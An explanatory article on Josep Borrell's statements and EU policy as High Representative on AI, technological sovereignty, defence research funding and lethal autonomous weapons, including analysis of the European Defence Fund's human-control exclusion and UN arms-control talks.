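# Josep Borrell on artificial intelligence, geopolitics and autonomous weapons, 2019–2024

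## Who Borrell is and what his office could decide

Josep Borrell Fontelles (born 1947) is a Spanish politician who served from December 2019 to November 2024 as the European Union's High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, the official who speaks for the EU's member states abroad when they agree on a position. He was also a Vice-President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which is why EU documents shorten his title to HR/VP. During those five years, artificial intelligence became a subject of foreign policy. Governments argued over which countries would control the technology, whether armies could let machines decide to kill, and whose rules AI companies would have to follow. Borrell spoke and wrote about all of these issues, but his office gave him real influence over some and very little over the rest. Many of his best-known remarks were his own opinion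 rather than EU policy.

### Training and career

Borrell studied aeronautical engineering in Madrid and then applied mathematics at Stanford. The Stanford Daily's *EU leader Josep Borrell calls for collective global action in Gaza and Ukraine* (2024) lists him as a 1975 master's graduate. He also holds a doctorate in economics. He taught mathematics to engineering students for about ten years, and for most of that time he also worked in the systems and information department of Cepsa, a Spanish oil company. When the host of a New York event in September 2024 wanted to question him as an economist, he replied "actually, I'm an engineer", according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *Navigating Europe's Challenges*.

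The training shows in the way he argues. The legal scholar J.H.H. Weiler (2020), in *Europe Must Learn Quickly to Speak the Language of Power*, interviewed him after almost a year in office, and Borrell explained the deadlocks of EU foreign policy with a distinction from mathematics. A budget is a continuous variable: negotiators can give one government a little more and another a little less until everyone signs. Many foreign policy choices are discrete. The EU recognises a government or it does not, and it launches a mission or it does not, so there is no midpoint at which to settle. (A ban on a class of weapons is arguably a choice of this sort too.)

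Borrell came to technology policy through telecommunications, which his portfolio as a Spanish minister from 1991 to 1996 included alongside public works and transport. In 1993 he threatened to block the EU's opening of telecoms markets unless Spain got extra time, because he wanted the network to reach everybody before competition began. In his written replies before taking office, *Answers to the European Parliament Questionnaire to the Commissioner-Designate*, he counted ten years of representing Spain in EU ministerial meetings, including those on transport and telecommunications. He therefore had experience negotiating European technology rules for a country that was behind.

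Between 2001 and 2003 he sat on the convention that drafted a constitution for the EU. He took part in its working group on foreign policy, which debated whether to merge the posts of the member states' foreign policy representative and the Commission's external relations chief. French voters rejected the constitution, but the Treaty of Lisbon kept the merged post, which Borrell later held. Before taking that post, he was President of the European Parliament from 2004 to 2007 and became Spain's foreign minister in June 2018.

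### The powers of the High Representative

The EU's 27 member states control foreign and defence policy. Their foreign ministers meet in the Foreign Affairs Council, which the High Representative chairs without a vote. Usually, the High Representative uses his right of initiative to make a proposal, which the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, prepares. National diplomats negotiate the text. The ministers then adopt it if no government objects, and the High Representative presents it publicly and oversees its execution. Borrell told Weiler that he was neither the EU's foreign minister nor a 28th minister at the table, and that his job was to build a common position. In his written answers he called himself an "honest broker", but added that he would promote what he believed to be in the EU's interest. Those two roles sometimes conflict, which caused much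 of the later confusion about whom he was speaking for.

Borrell constantly complained that EU foreign policy decisions required unanimity. In early 2020 one country held up a naval operation to enforce the arms embargo on Libya, although it had no navy and would not have taken part. In New York he asked Americans to imagine needing the agreement of all fifty state governors for every foreign policy decision. The EU treaties offer ways around a veto. A government can abstain "constructively", which lets the others go ahead, and ministers can take certain decisions by qualified majority (55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population). Governments rarely use these options. Borrell pointed out to Weiler that ministers could have adopted sanctions against Belarus by majority in 2020 but chose to wait for consensus. In *The difficult process of learning to “speak the language of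 power”*, a review of his own record written at the end of his term, Borrell (2024) estimated that unanimity had often delayed the EU by weeks or even months. He proposed requiring a very large majority instead, or unanimity minus one or two states, a change that every government would have to approve.

Borrell had several roles in defence but limited power, because national governments pay for the armies and choose the equipment. He chaired the meetings of defence ministers, headed the European Defence Agency (EDA), which coordinates military innovation and procurement, and launched work on the Strategic Compass, the EU's 2022 security and defence plan. Coordination alone did not bring governments to their own target for joint purchasing. By Borrell's figures, they made only 18% of their military purchases jointly, against the 35% they had set as a target years before.

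Borrell's role in the Commission was to coordinate. In *Mission letter*, von der Leyen (2019), the incoming Commission President, asked him as Vice-President to chair a group of commissioners on external affairs, brief his colleagues weekly on foreign policy, make the EU's defence work consistent and look for chances to use majority voting. The letter contains no task on artificial intelligence. Margrethe Vestager, the Executive Vice-President for a "Europe fit for the Digital Age", and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, were responsible for digital policy and led the work on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. Since commissioners decide collectively, Borrell shared formal responsibility for proposing the law, and he could also recommend it to foreign governments.

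Borrell also had no authority over trade. He reads the Lisbon Treaty as intending the High Representative to chair the trade ministers too, and complained that the EU had not applied this for years. In his view, this left trade policy separate from foreign policy. Grabbe and Pisani-Ferry (2024), of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, also criticised the design of the job. They wrote that it dated from a world of law and principles in which the EU attracted others by its prosperity, and that economic security had since become a far bigger priority.

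So the weight of Borrell's remarks on AI depends on the subject. He could speak for the whole EU on autonomous weapons if all its governments had accepted the position, but he was only one voice among the commissioners on the regulation of commercial AI.

### "The language of power"

On 7 October 2019, when the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee examined him as a candidate, Borrell set out the premise behind nearly everything he later said about technology. The prepared text of his opening statement, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Intervención del ministro en su comparecencia ante la Comisión de Asuntos Exteriores* (2019), begins from the claim that the world had changed for the worse since the fall of the Berlin Wall. Borrell said that power politics was displacing agreed rules, and that states were turning trade, technology and finance into "political weapons". He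 argued that the EU already had the means to respond: a common trade policy, large budgets, a wide diplomatic network and the ability to set standards that others follow. But it lacked a strategy to combine them. He also wanted a stronger international role for the euro and more capacity for military action. He concluded that the EU "has to learn to use the language of power".

In the interview with Weiler a year later, he recalled the verb as "speak" instead, as most people now quote it, and predicted that the phrase would become the landmark quotation of his mandate. According to Agence Europe's *Josep Borrell's candidacy for the post of High Representative* (2019), the committee coordinators of every political group except the far-right Identity and Democracy backed him the day after his hearing.

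Borrell's written answers are more specific about weapons. He wrote that modern conflicts have moved mainly from trenches to cyberspace and to fields such as trade, monetary policy and access to raw materials. The weapons he listed included cyber and hybrid attacks, sanctions, tariffs, currency devaluations and forced technology transfers, in which a state makes foreign companies hand over know-how as a condition of doing business there. He did not list AI, nor did he mention it in his opening statement. But his reasoning clearly applies to it. If a state can use control over a technology to coerce others, then a technology that whole economies and armies need is a matter for foreign ministers.

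The part of the diagnosis about trenches was wrong within three years, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought back war between armies on European soil. In September 2024, Borrell told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he had come to Brussels as a diplomat but that people increasingly regarded him as a defence minister. The part about economic weapons held up better. His example was gas. Europeans had bought about 40% of their supply from Russia, believing that countries that depend on each other do not fight, and the dependence then became a threat. The EU, he said, "was built against the idea of power", so its governments were slow to see a commercial tie as a weakness.

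The meaning of the phrase shifted with events. In 2020 Borrell told Weiler that Europe's might was "not the military component", and that the EU had plenty of levers but too little political will to pull them together. In the same interview he extended the argument to AI, describing a "regulatory vacuum" in AI and cyber affairs that like-minded states should fill jointly, or each power would try to impose its own standards. Four years later, in his review, he wrote that the call had "primarily concerned" defence. Both readings have some basis in the 2019 speech, where military capacity was one item among several. The difference is one of emphasis, but it helps to give the year when quoting the slogan.

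In the review, Borrell also assesses what came of it. He saw the most movement in economic policy: laws to discipline the large online platforms, closer screening of foreign investment, action against subsidised competitors, tighter controls on sensitive exports and large-scale sanctions. He writes "we" throughout, although his own part in these measures varied. His office handled sanctions, but most of the other measures came from commissioners responsible for trade, competition or the internal market, and some were under way before he arrived. The measures are evidence that the EU moved in the direction he had called for, but much weaker evidence that he caused the change. He also acknowledged shortcomings, above all a "huge technological backlog" that the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had documented in a 2024 report on European competitiveness.

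### Personal opinion and agreed position

Borrell published many of his thoughts on technology in a blog called *A Window on the World*, on the website of the EEAS. In his introduction there, he explained that the duties of his office did not always let him speak as clearly as he would like, and that he would present "my personal views". Borrell (2022) also calls it a personal blog in *European foreign policy in times of COVID19*, one of the yearly books that collect the posts. The posts are still easy to mistake for official EU positions, because they appeared under the EU's emblem, next to official speeches, and their author was the EU's chief diplomat. A post may accurately describe an EU decision or announce what Borrell was about to propose, but the post itself does not commit any government or the Commission.

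Official statements need similar care. Feron (2015), in *The EU High Representative’s Declaratory Diplomacy*, sorted 1,753 statements and declarations from the term of Catherine Ashton, the first person to hold the combined post. A "declaration by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union" goes to every member state for approval before publication, while a "statement by the High Representative" skips this step and represents only its author. Declarations were less common than statements in every year he studied. Like earlier researchers, he doubted whether foreign governments notice the difference. The table adds the other forms in which Borrell's words reached the public.

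| Form | Who has to agree | Whose position it is |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy decision or conclusions of the Council | All member states, as a rule | The EU's; decisions are legally binding on the member states, conclusions are political commitments |
| Declaration on behalf of the EU | All member states | The EU's |
| Statement by the High Representative | The High Representative | His own, in his official role |
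| Written reply to a member of the European Parliament | The High Representative, answering for the Commission | The Commission's |
| Speech, interview or blog post | Borrell | His own, except where he reports an agreed text |

Borrell deliberately used the freedom described in the third row. He acknowledged to Weiler that critics objected to statements that not all member states supported, but said he preferred to take the lead if a strong majority was behind him. He thought a quick and substantial text from 25 governments could be worth more than a thin one from 27 several days later. He conceded that the text from 25 would not legally be a position of the Union.

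Borrell sometimes distinguished his own views from agreed policy. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he reported the ban on Ukraine firing Western weapons into Russia and said he disagreed with it. At other times governments made the distinction. In October 2022 he caused widespread offence by comparing Europe to a garden and most of the rest of the world to a jungle. The Irish government told its parliament, the Oireachtas (2022), that the comments were "a matter for him to address" and that it did not agree with them, but confirmed that he had the mandate to conduct the EU's foreign policy. His statements on AI can be treated the same way, by checking for a Council text behind them and attributing them to Borrell if there is none.

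### After 2024

Borrell left office on 30 November 2024, and Kaja Kallas, a former prime minister of Estonia, succeeded him. Borrell is now president of CIDOB, an international affairs research centre in Barcelona (Agenda Pública, 2026). In June 2026 he was still urging the EU to rely less on the United States, particularly for technology and energy, according to Brussels Signal's *Borrell warns war is ‘a possible reality’ in Europe* (2026).

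## Technological dependence, defence research and the rivalry between the United States and China

Borrell based his case for a more independent Europe on a premise from his 2019 hearing, that states use economic ties as weapons. He argued that Europe depends on other countries for AI, advanced chips and drones, so a contest between the United States and China could damage it even if it stayed out. He wanted European governments to invest together in their own technology while still working with partners they trust. EU officials describe this goal as strategic autonomy, the ability to act alone when necessary, and technological sovereignty, the ability to develop critical technologies or obtain them reliably without a dependence that others can exploit.

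### The price of autonomy

In December 2020 a Euronews correspondent asked Borrell whether Europe could catch up in technologies such as 5G or would have to keep relying on other powers (Lazaro, 2020, *EU will lose supremacy unless it invests more, diplomacy chief tells Euronews*). He compared Europe to a young man who leaves his parents' home and has to start paying rent. Living under American military protection was cheaper, he said, but it made Europe dependent, and the same was true of technology. He thought China understood the value of technological supremacy because it had missed the industrial revolution and then suffered a century of humiliations. He said Europe had held that supremacy "until now" and could lose it by investing too little.

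That was generous to Europe, since people at the 2020 Munich Security Conference widely regarded the EU as at best a mediator between two real technological powers, the United States and China, according to *Geo-tech politics*, an analysis by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations. The analysis also explains that dependence turns into pressure because a state that dominates a technology can supply or withhold it, and ask for changes in foreign policy in return. This part of Borrell's argument became agreed EU policy. In the Council of the EU's *A Strategic Compass for Security and Defence* (2022), the member states declared that interdependence was "increasingly conflictual" and counted data and technology standards among the instruments of political competition.

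The word "autonomy" caused trouble because some governments took it to mean a wish to break with NATO. A day after the Euronews interview appeared, Borrell insisted at the European Defence Agency's annual conference that autonomy "does not mean autarky or protectionism", and said three times that the EU had to strengthen its work with partners (*Remarks by the High Representative/Vice-President Josep Borrell at the annual virtual conference*, 2020). He emphasised waste more than the size of budgets. European armed forces flew 1,700 fighter aircraft of 16 types, and their 130 corvettes, frigates and destroyers came in more than 30 types, compared with four in the United States.

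### Chips, drones and the money for AI

Borrell visited California in May 2024 and met technology executives and state politicians. In the EEAS blog post *Three lessons from California*, he cited figures from the AI Index, a yearly Stanford University survey, showing that private investment in AI in 2023 was €62.5 billion in the United States, about €9 billion in the EU and the UK together, and €7.3 billion in China. The comparison probably overstates Europe's position, because it leaves out state money. He also cited an estimate by the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, that China's industrial subsidies are three to nine times as high as those of the major OECD countries.

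The American lead over China in private AI investment has since grown. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private AI investment worldwide rose by 127.5% in 2025, and the United States invested 23 times as much as China. In Borrell's figures for 2023, it invested eight to nine times as much. American investment in generative AI far exceeded that of China and Europe combined.

Borrell thought Europe could do little about some causes of its weakness, such as its many languages and a different attitude to risk, but that it could make capital easier to raise. Europeans hold about €33 trillion in private savings, but their capital markets remain divided along national lines, so growing companies struggle to raise large sums. He backed a proposal by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, for a "Savings and Investments Union" that would direct more of this money to European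 technology. He wanted governments to spend on supercomputers and quantum technology in particular, since companies need computing capacity to train large AI models.

He also argued that Europe's position was better than it looked. In Silicon Valley he met Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, the American company that designs the most advanced AI chips. Huang, whose company sells the chips that countries would need to develop their own AI, told him that no country should outsource it. But no one could make NVIDIA's best chips without equipment from ASML, a Dutch company that relies on thousands of suppliers in the EU.

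This is better evidence of mutual dependence than of sovereignty. ASML gives Europe bargaining power because chipmakers elsewhere would suffer if it stopped supplying machines. Europeans would suffer too, since the supply chain from those machines to finished chips runs through Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. In 2026 the EU still depended on other countries to design and manufacture advanced chips, according to Digital Watch's *The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power*. Borrell's other encouraging example was praise from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for the European physicists and mathematicians who had worked on its models, but Anthropic is an American company and owns those models.

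In *Defence technologies*, an EEAS blog post from that autumn, Borrell explained why commercial technology matters to armies. Radar, the internet and GPS began as military projects and later reached civilians. Today technology often moves the other way, because developing an advanced chip costs billions, which only a large commercial market can repay. He cited Ukraine, where Microsoft protected government systems from cyberattack, Starlink kept the army connected and commercial drones served as models for military ones. A weak civilian technology sector therefore becomes a military problem. He gave the example of DJI, a Chinese company that makes an estimated 70% of the world's commercial drones. Microsoft and Starlink are both American, however, so the war also supports his argument for trusted partners.

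### "Strong allies, but we are not aligned"

Borrell gave his fullest account of the US-China rivalry on 14 May 2024, in his *Speech by High Representative/Vice-President Josep Borrell at the Hoover Institution, Stanford* (2024). He said the United States had kept its share of the world economy at about 25% for thirty years, while the EU's share had shrunk. Europe therefore risked becoming "collateral damage" in a competition that would dominate international relations for decades. He also said Europe now depended on China for the raw materials of the digital revolution as much as it had once depended on Russia for oil and gas.

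The damage he had in mind would come mainly through trade. The Biden administration had just imposed tariffs of 100% on Chinese electric vehicles. Chinese factories were producing more than Chinese consumers bought, so goods shut out of America would go to Europe, which he said would become the "adjustment variable". American subsidies also did damage by drawing investment away from European companies. When American friends told him that Europe should simply do the same, he replied that the EU had no treasury able to provide hundreds of billions, and that if each government subsidised its own companies, they would break up the EU's internal market.

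In this context, he called the EU and the United States "strong allies, but we are not aligned, in particular on China". This was his own assessment. In the Compass, the member states agreed that the United States is the EU's "staunchest and most important strategic partner" and that China is a partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival. Borrell wanted "de-risking", which means reducing dangerous dependencies without cutting off trade. He did not ask Europe to stand halfway between the United States and China, and he wanted Washington and Brussels to coordinate their measures so that they would not each pay separately for the adjustment. If China did not respond, he was ready to use anti-dumping duties and the EU's newer rules against foreign subsidies.

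His examples at Stanford were cars, solar panels and batteries, so the speech is only indirect evidence about AI. The dispute over 5G mobile networks fits his argument more closely. ECFR recounts that the first Trump administration pressed European governments to exclude Chinese suppliers and treated the choice as a test of the alliance. Europeans had an alternative because two of the world's leading 5G suppliers were European, but they have no equivalent in advanced AI chips.

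### Research money and the "defence-irrelevant" warning

Borrell made his best-known statement on military technology at the EDA conference in December 2021, when he warned that without heavy investment in innovation "we will become defence-irrelevant" (Stickings, *EU armies 'face irrelevance' as they trail Google in tech race*). Europeans would still have armies and parades, he said, but these would count for nothing in power politics. He expected AI, among other technologies, to change warfare. *Innovation in Europe Prospects for an EDA Defence Innovation Hub* (Scott, 2022) quotes a longer passage, in which Borrell asked the EU and its governments to do much more "together", and to start immediately.

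Borrell's statistics on defence research need some care because he used two measures. In 2021 he said that the member states had spent €2.5 billion the previous year on defence research and technology, a narrower measure that covers only the early stages of the work. The wider measure, defence research and development (R&D), also includes turning the results into equipment. For 2021, Research Professional News' *R&D spending rose by almost 20 per cent to €9 billion* gives €3.6 billion on the narrower measure and €9 billion on the wider one. Borrell also said that Google spent almost ten times as much on R&D as all the EU's defence ministries, but he seems to have compared Google's entire R&D with the ministries' early-stage research. On the wider measure, the ministries spent roughly €7.5 billion in 2020, which would make the ratio a little over three.

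In autumn 2024 Borrell used the wider measure of defence research spending, comparing €14.4 billion a year in the EU with €130 billion in the United States, which he called "ten times more". His figures give a ratio of about nine. The European Defence Agency (2025) later put the EU's total for 2024 at €13 billion, which would raise the ratio to ten.

The European Defence Agency's newest figures are higher. *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) reports R&D spending of €17 billion for 2025, and the accompanying announcement, *EU defence spending* (2026), puts expected spending for 2026 at €20 billion. The table lists the two measures separately. The agency adjusts for inflation from a different base year in each edition, so the figures show the trend more reliably than the exact growth.

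| Year | Early-stage research and technology | All defence R&D | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €2.5 billion | – | Stickings |
| 2021 | €3.6 billion | €9 billion | Research Professional News |
| 2024 | €5 billion | €13 billion | European Defence Agency |
| 2025 | – | €17 billion | European Defence Agency |
| 2026 (forecast) | – | €20 billion | European Defence Agency |

The share of defence budgets spent on R&D has hardly changed. In *Opening remarks by High Representative Josep Borrell during the Annual Conference*, Borrell (2022) put total defence spending in 2021 at €214 billion, so R&D took about 4.2% of it. In 2025 R&D took 4.0% of €418 billion. Governments responded to the war mainly by buying equipment. Early-stage research spending fell by almost 6% in 2022 while budgets grew, and in his *Speech by High Representative/Vice-President Josep Borrell at the EDA Annual Conference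 2023* (2023) Borrell warned governments that they could not "spend more, invest more and research less". The European Defence Agency says the gap between spending on buying equipment and spending on developing it is still widening.

### What the Strategic Compass promised and what followed

In the Strategic Compass, approved on 21 March 2022, the member states turned some of these concerns into commitments. They named AI, quantum computing, advanced propulsion, biotechnology, nanotechnology and new materials as technologies reshaping military affairs. They promised to make "intensive use" of AI, quantum computing and big data in cyber operations, to cooperate more with NATO on such technologies, and to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. They also promised to start an innovation hub inside the EDA and regular monitoring of critical technologies in 2022. The Compass sets no spending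 target for AI. *Will the Strategic Compass be a game-changer for EU security and defence?*, an analysis by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, criticised it for not saying which emerging technologies were crucial to European security. This criticism is largely fair, because the Compass gives semiconductors, cloud computing, quantum computing and AI as examples of critical dependencies but does not rank them, and it leaves the detailed work to the monitoring body.

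The Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI) was set up on schedule. Its origins predate the Compass. In May 2021 the Foreign Affairs Council asked Borrell to present options for strengthening the EDA's role in innovation, according to a European Defence Agency factsheet. Defence ministers approved the hub on 17 May 2022 as a platform for cooperation among the member states, according to the European Defence Agency's *Hub for EU Defence Innovation Established within EDA* (2022). The agency staffed it with its own personnel. Two years later, Borrell credited it in his post with helping armed forces to identify gaps and specify what they needed. The Commission funded companies through a separate scheme, which awarded €225 million to about 400 of them in 2024. HEDI is therefore a real but modest result of Borrell's work, and in 2026 the agency still found that fragmentation kept research from becoming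 usable equipment.

The Commission runs the monitoring body, the Observatory of Critical Technologies, which it had planned in February 2021, a year before the Compass. Under the criteria in the Commission's *The EU Observatory of Critical Technologies*, a technology is critical only if, among other conditions, the EU has no source of its own and no unrestricted access to foreign ones. This is nearly the reverse of the definition of technological sovereignty. The Commission planned to assess 12 space and defence technologies by 2025, and its roadmaps now feed into the EU's space research programme for 2026–2027. The reports are classified and the roadmaps are restricted. The public description concentrates on electronic components and equipment and does not mention AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Observatory has examined the AI dependencies that the Compass assigned to it.

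### Joint debt and the objections

Near the end of his term, Borrell concluded that existing budgets were too small. The European Defence Fund, the EU's main instrument for joint military research, has about €8 billion for seven years, or little more than €1.1 billion a year. In *Defence technologies* he argued that governments should not wait for the next long-term budget in 2028 but should consider borrowing together, as they had during the pandemic, to expand the defence industry. This was his personal proposal. He acknowledged that common debt might equip the armies of countries that had made little effort of their own, but answered that governments would agree quickly if they truly saw Russia as a threat to the EU's existence. His answer explains why governments might accept this unfairness, but the unfairness would remain.

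The EU has since gone part of the way by offering governments defence loans under a programme called Security Action for Europe (SAFE). Each government must repay what it borrows, which reduces the problem of fairness but helps indebted countries less than a grant would. The European Defence Agency said in July 2026 that it could not yet measure how much the programme had added to national budgets.

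National control is a harder obstacle. In his 2023 speech Borrell traced it to the French parliament's refusal in the 1950s to ratify a treaty creating a European army. He accepted that a country expecting an invasion across the plains of Central Europe has real reasons to buy different weapons from one that sends troops to African deserts. He also acknowledged that economists disagree about fragmentation. Fewer manufacturers bring economies of scale, while more bring competition and perhaps more innovation, and Americans were asking whether they had too few. His case for joint research is therefore stronger than his case for fewer companies.

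EU governments can evidently find the money for defence. They spent 1.5% of GDP on it in 2023, when the extra €75 billion or so a year needed to reach 2% looked prohibitive, but by 2025 they were spending 2.2%. Their aims for this spending are less clear. Csernatoni (2026), writing for the think tank Carnegie, argues that the EU is funding military technology quickly without a sufficiently explicit plan for the kind of war, power and autonomy the technology is meant to serve.

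Stickings noted in 2021 that some governments were also reluctant to loosen their ties with Washington. Borrell always answered that nothing could replace NATO in defending European territory and that a stronger Europe would be a better ally. He answered the charge of protectionism similarly, saying that Europe should expand its partnerships with trusted countries. But he also wanted financial incentives for joint European production, which are designed to favour European suppliers. How protectionist his programme would be depends on which foreign countries count as trusted, and he never listed them.

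### Dependence on the United States in 2026

At a business gathering in Catalonia in June 2026, Borrell called for Europe to rely less on the United States. Brussels Signal reported that he listed a growing distance from Washington among four major shifts in the world order. He rejected both a return to Russian energy and closer ties with China, and said that Europe had to develop its own capabilities. He thought President Trump's demand that allies spend 5% of output on defence was excessive, but that 2% was too little for Europe as a whole. At Stanford two years earlier, he had thanked Americans for the liquefied gas that helped Europe give up Russian supplies, but he now counted American energy among the dependencies that Europe should reduce.

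The Commission had presented a technological sovereignty package on 3 June, eight days before that speech. The package adds a legal test of dependence, which his general argument had lacked. Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, public bodies would choose among four levels of assurance for cloud and AI services, based on their own risk assessment. According to Digital Watch, the first level requires providers to process and store data in the EU, and the third requires European ownership and control. The act also aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and a revised Chips Act would allow more state aid for semiconductor plants.

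The package came a year and a half after Borrell left the Commission and shows how widely others had come to share his diagnosis. Both acts were still proposals needing agreement from the European Parliament and the member states, a process that took about two years for the first Chips Act. Digital Watch expects a dispute over whether the United States and the Asian chip producers will accept the measures as proportionate or call them a market distortion. Much may depend on an exception at the third level, under which the Commission could recognise providers from outside the EU. Officials would have to decide which foreign companies Europe can safely depend on.

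## Autonomous weapons and human control

Borrell could speak for all the EU member states on autonomous weapons because they had agreed on a position before he took office. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In August 2019 EU diplomats were still asking other governments for a preliminary working definition, according to the EEAS's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), and governments have not agreed on one since. They discuss the subject mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work and decides by consensus.

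### The inherited position and Borrell's answer to Parliament

Federica Mogherini, Borrell's predecessor, presented the EU's position to the European Parliament in September 2018. The EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018) lists four points:

- International law applies to all weapons, including human rights law and international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.
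- Humans must make the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable.
- The CCW is the right place to discuss and regulate these weapons.
- Policy should not hamper civilian research, including research on AI.

Human control and freedom of research can conflict, since the same image-recognition software can guide a delivery drone or an armed one.

Two years later, Borrell repeated three of the four points when he answered *Parliamentary question* E-004779/2020 on the Commission's behalf. He wrote that armies must develop and use all weapons in line with international law, that the CCW is the relevant forum, and that governments should avoid hampering research. He put more stress on research than Mogherini had, dropping the word "civilian" from her phrase "civilian research" and singling out "innovation in high-technology industries".

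Borrell left out the general rule that humans must decide on lethal force. He brought up human control only at the end of his answer, as a condition for money from the European Defence Fund (EDF). He did mention the 11 guiding principles that the CCW experts had agreed in 2019, one of which keeps humans responsible for decisions to use weapons. The omission did not change EU policy, because the member states restated the full rule in November 2021.

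### What the European Defence Fund will not pay for

Borrell was describing a draft under which the fund would not support autonomous weapons that "do not envisage" meaningful human control. The wording differs slightly in Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which bars funding for such weapons if they are "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over how they choose and attack targets, but only where the targets are humans.

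The Commission's original proposal mentioned autonomy only in the preamble. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek 2024), a paper for the campaign group Article 36, describes how Parliament added a binding exclusion. Parliament's first version covered weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final text is narrower, and almost every phrase in it is open to interpretation, but all 27 governments voted for it. Turek calls it the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

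| Words in Article 10(6) | Effect | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "actions for the development of" | Stops EU money for developing the weapon | Governments can still develop it with their own money |
| "lethal autonomous weapons" | Names the excluded category | The regulation defines 24 terms, but not this one |
| "without the possibility for meaningful human control" | Allows a design that lets a person take control | How much control is "meaningful", and whether soldiers will use it |
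| "over selection and engagement decisions" | Covers both choosing a target and attacking it | Whether approving an area or a type of target counts as selection |
| "when carrying out strikes against humans" | Limits the exclusion to attacks on people | Attacks on vehicles or buildings with people inside |
| "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes" | Keeps these eligible for funding | Which weapons count as defensive |

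The word "possibility" makes this a test of design. A weapon with a switch between manual and automatic modes would probably pass, even if soldiers always left it on automatic in battle. A practical reason for testing design is that the fund does not pay for the production or use of weapons, so the Commission can only judge what a consortium plans to build.

Suppose a consortium seeks funding for a drone that flies to a given area, recognises tanks with its camera and attacks one without human approval. On a narrow reading, the exclusion does not apply because the drone strikes a vehicle. The drafting history supports this reading, because the legislators replaced "individual targets" with "humans". Turek also connects the clause with the campaign against anti-personnel weapons, whose sensors detect people. On a wider reading, the strike is against humans because the tank's crew of three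 or four are likely to die. The word "lethal" somewhat supports this reading. The narrow reading fits the text better, but it makes the protection depend on whether the software searches for soldiers or for the vehicles they are in.

The wording on control is also difficult to apply. If an operator can watch the drone's video and call off the attack, control is possible and the project is eligible on either reading. But armies want drones that can finish an attack alone largely because the enemy jams radio links. Once the link fails, the operator's only contribution is the earlier choice of area and target type, and the regulation does not settle whether that is enough. The consortium might also argue that a drone that stops invading tanks is a defensive countermeasure. That argument seems weak, because the legislators put countermeasures next to early warning systems, which suggests that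 they meant defences against incoming attacks.

In practice, officials would have to decide whether a weapon meets the test of meaningful human control. Applicants must tell the Commission which functions of a weapon are autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. The Commission screens the proposals with independent experts and must reject any that it finds ethically unacceptable, even if Article 10(6) does not exclude them. Turek recommended that the officials explain at international meetings how they apply the test. The same article also bars funding for any weapon that applicable international law prohibits, so international law could settle part of the question.

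### Why the EU did not call for a ban

The European Parliament wanted to go further than the governments. Its 2018 resolution, which Turek quotes, called for "an international ban on the development, production and use" of autonomous weapons that can strike without meaningful human control. The EEAS presented the resolution as reflecting Mogherini's position, which it did on human control but not on the ban. In January 2021, Parliament voted 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, to adopt a report that sought an EU strategy to prohibit such weapons. Like the resolution, the report did not bind the member states. It also dealt with civilian uses of AI and its use by public authorities, so the vote is an imperfect measure of support for a ban.

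The EU did not follow Parliament mainly because member governments disagreed. According to Turek, some argued that special rules for autonomous weapons that target people were unnecessary or unworkable. Some also opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks, although they accepted it in the defence fund. Because foreign policy requires unanimity, Borrell could say no more for the EU than the most reluctant government would accept.

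Member states also control their own defence policy. All 27 are parties to the CCW, while the EU is only an observer (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU*). Borrell's diplomats could make statements in Geneva but not vote.

The consensus rule is a weaker explanation. Any party can block a treaty in the CCW, and Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules, but governments can still demand measures they expect others to block, as Austria, Belgium and Ireland did in 2026. The rule does help to explain the cautious language the EU chose for a forum that includes the major military powers. A ban without those powers would leave the weapons with the armies most likely to use them.

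### The EU at the United Nations, 2021–2024

The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the 6th Review Conference* (2021) set out the member states' position for the CCW's five-yearly review. The member states restored the rule missing from Borrell's answer, that human beings must make the decisions on lethal force. They expected the CCW "to deliver results" but did not ask for a treaty. The conference that December gave the experts ten more days of meetings, which fell "shockingly short" of what was needed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*.

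Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made consensus harder. The EU complained in the EEAS's *EU lines to take* (2022) that procedural disputes took up two days of the March 2022 session and forced the experts to meet informally. At the second session that year, the EU endorsed the two-tier approach. The EEAS's *EU Lines to Take* separates weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law from weapons with autonomous features that can. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. States would prohibit the unlawful weapons and regulate the others.

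Governments that wanted a ban and those that opposed one could both agree on this approach, but it postpones the hard question of which features make a weapon unlawful. Existing law already forbids using a weapon that an army cannot use lawfully, so a prohibition would add something only if states specified those features, such as an inability to limit where or for how long the weapon searches for targets.

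In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, adopted resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. No EU state voted against it or abstained. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report, so voting for it did not mean supporting a treaty. When the report appeared, the EU only took note of it as helpful to the CCW experts.

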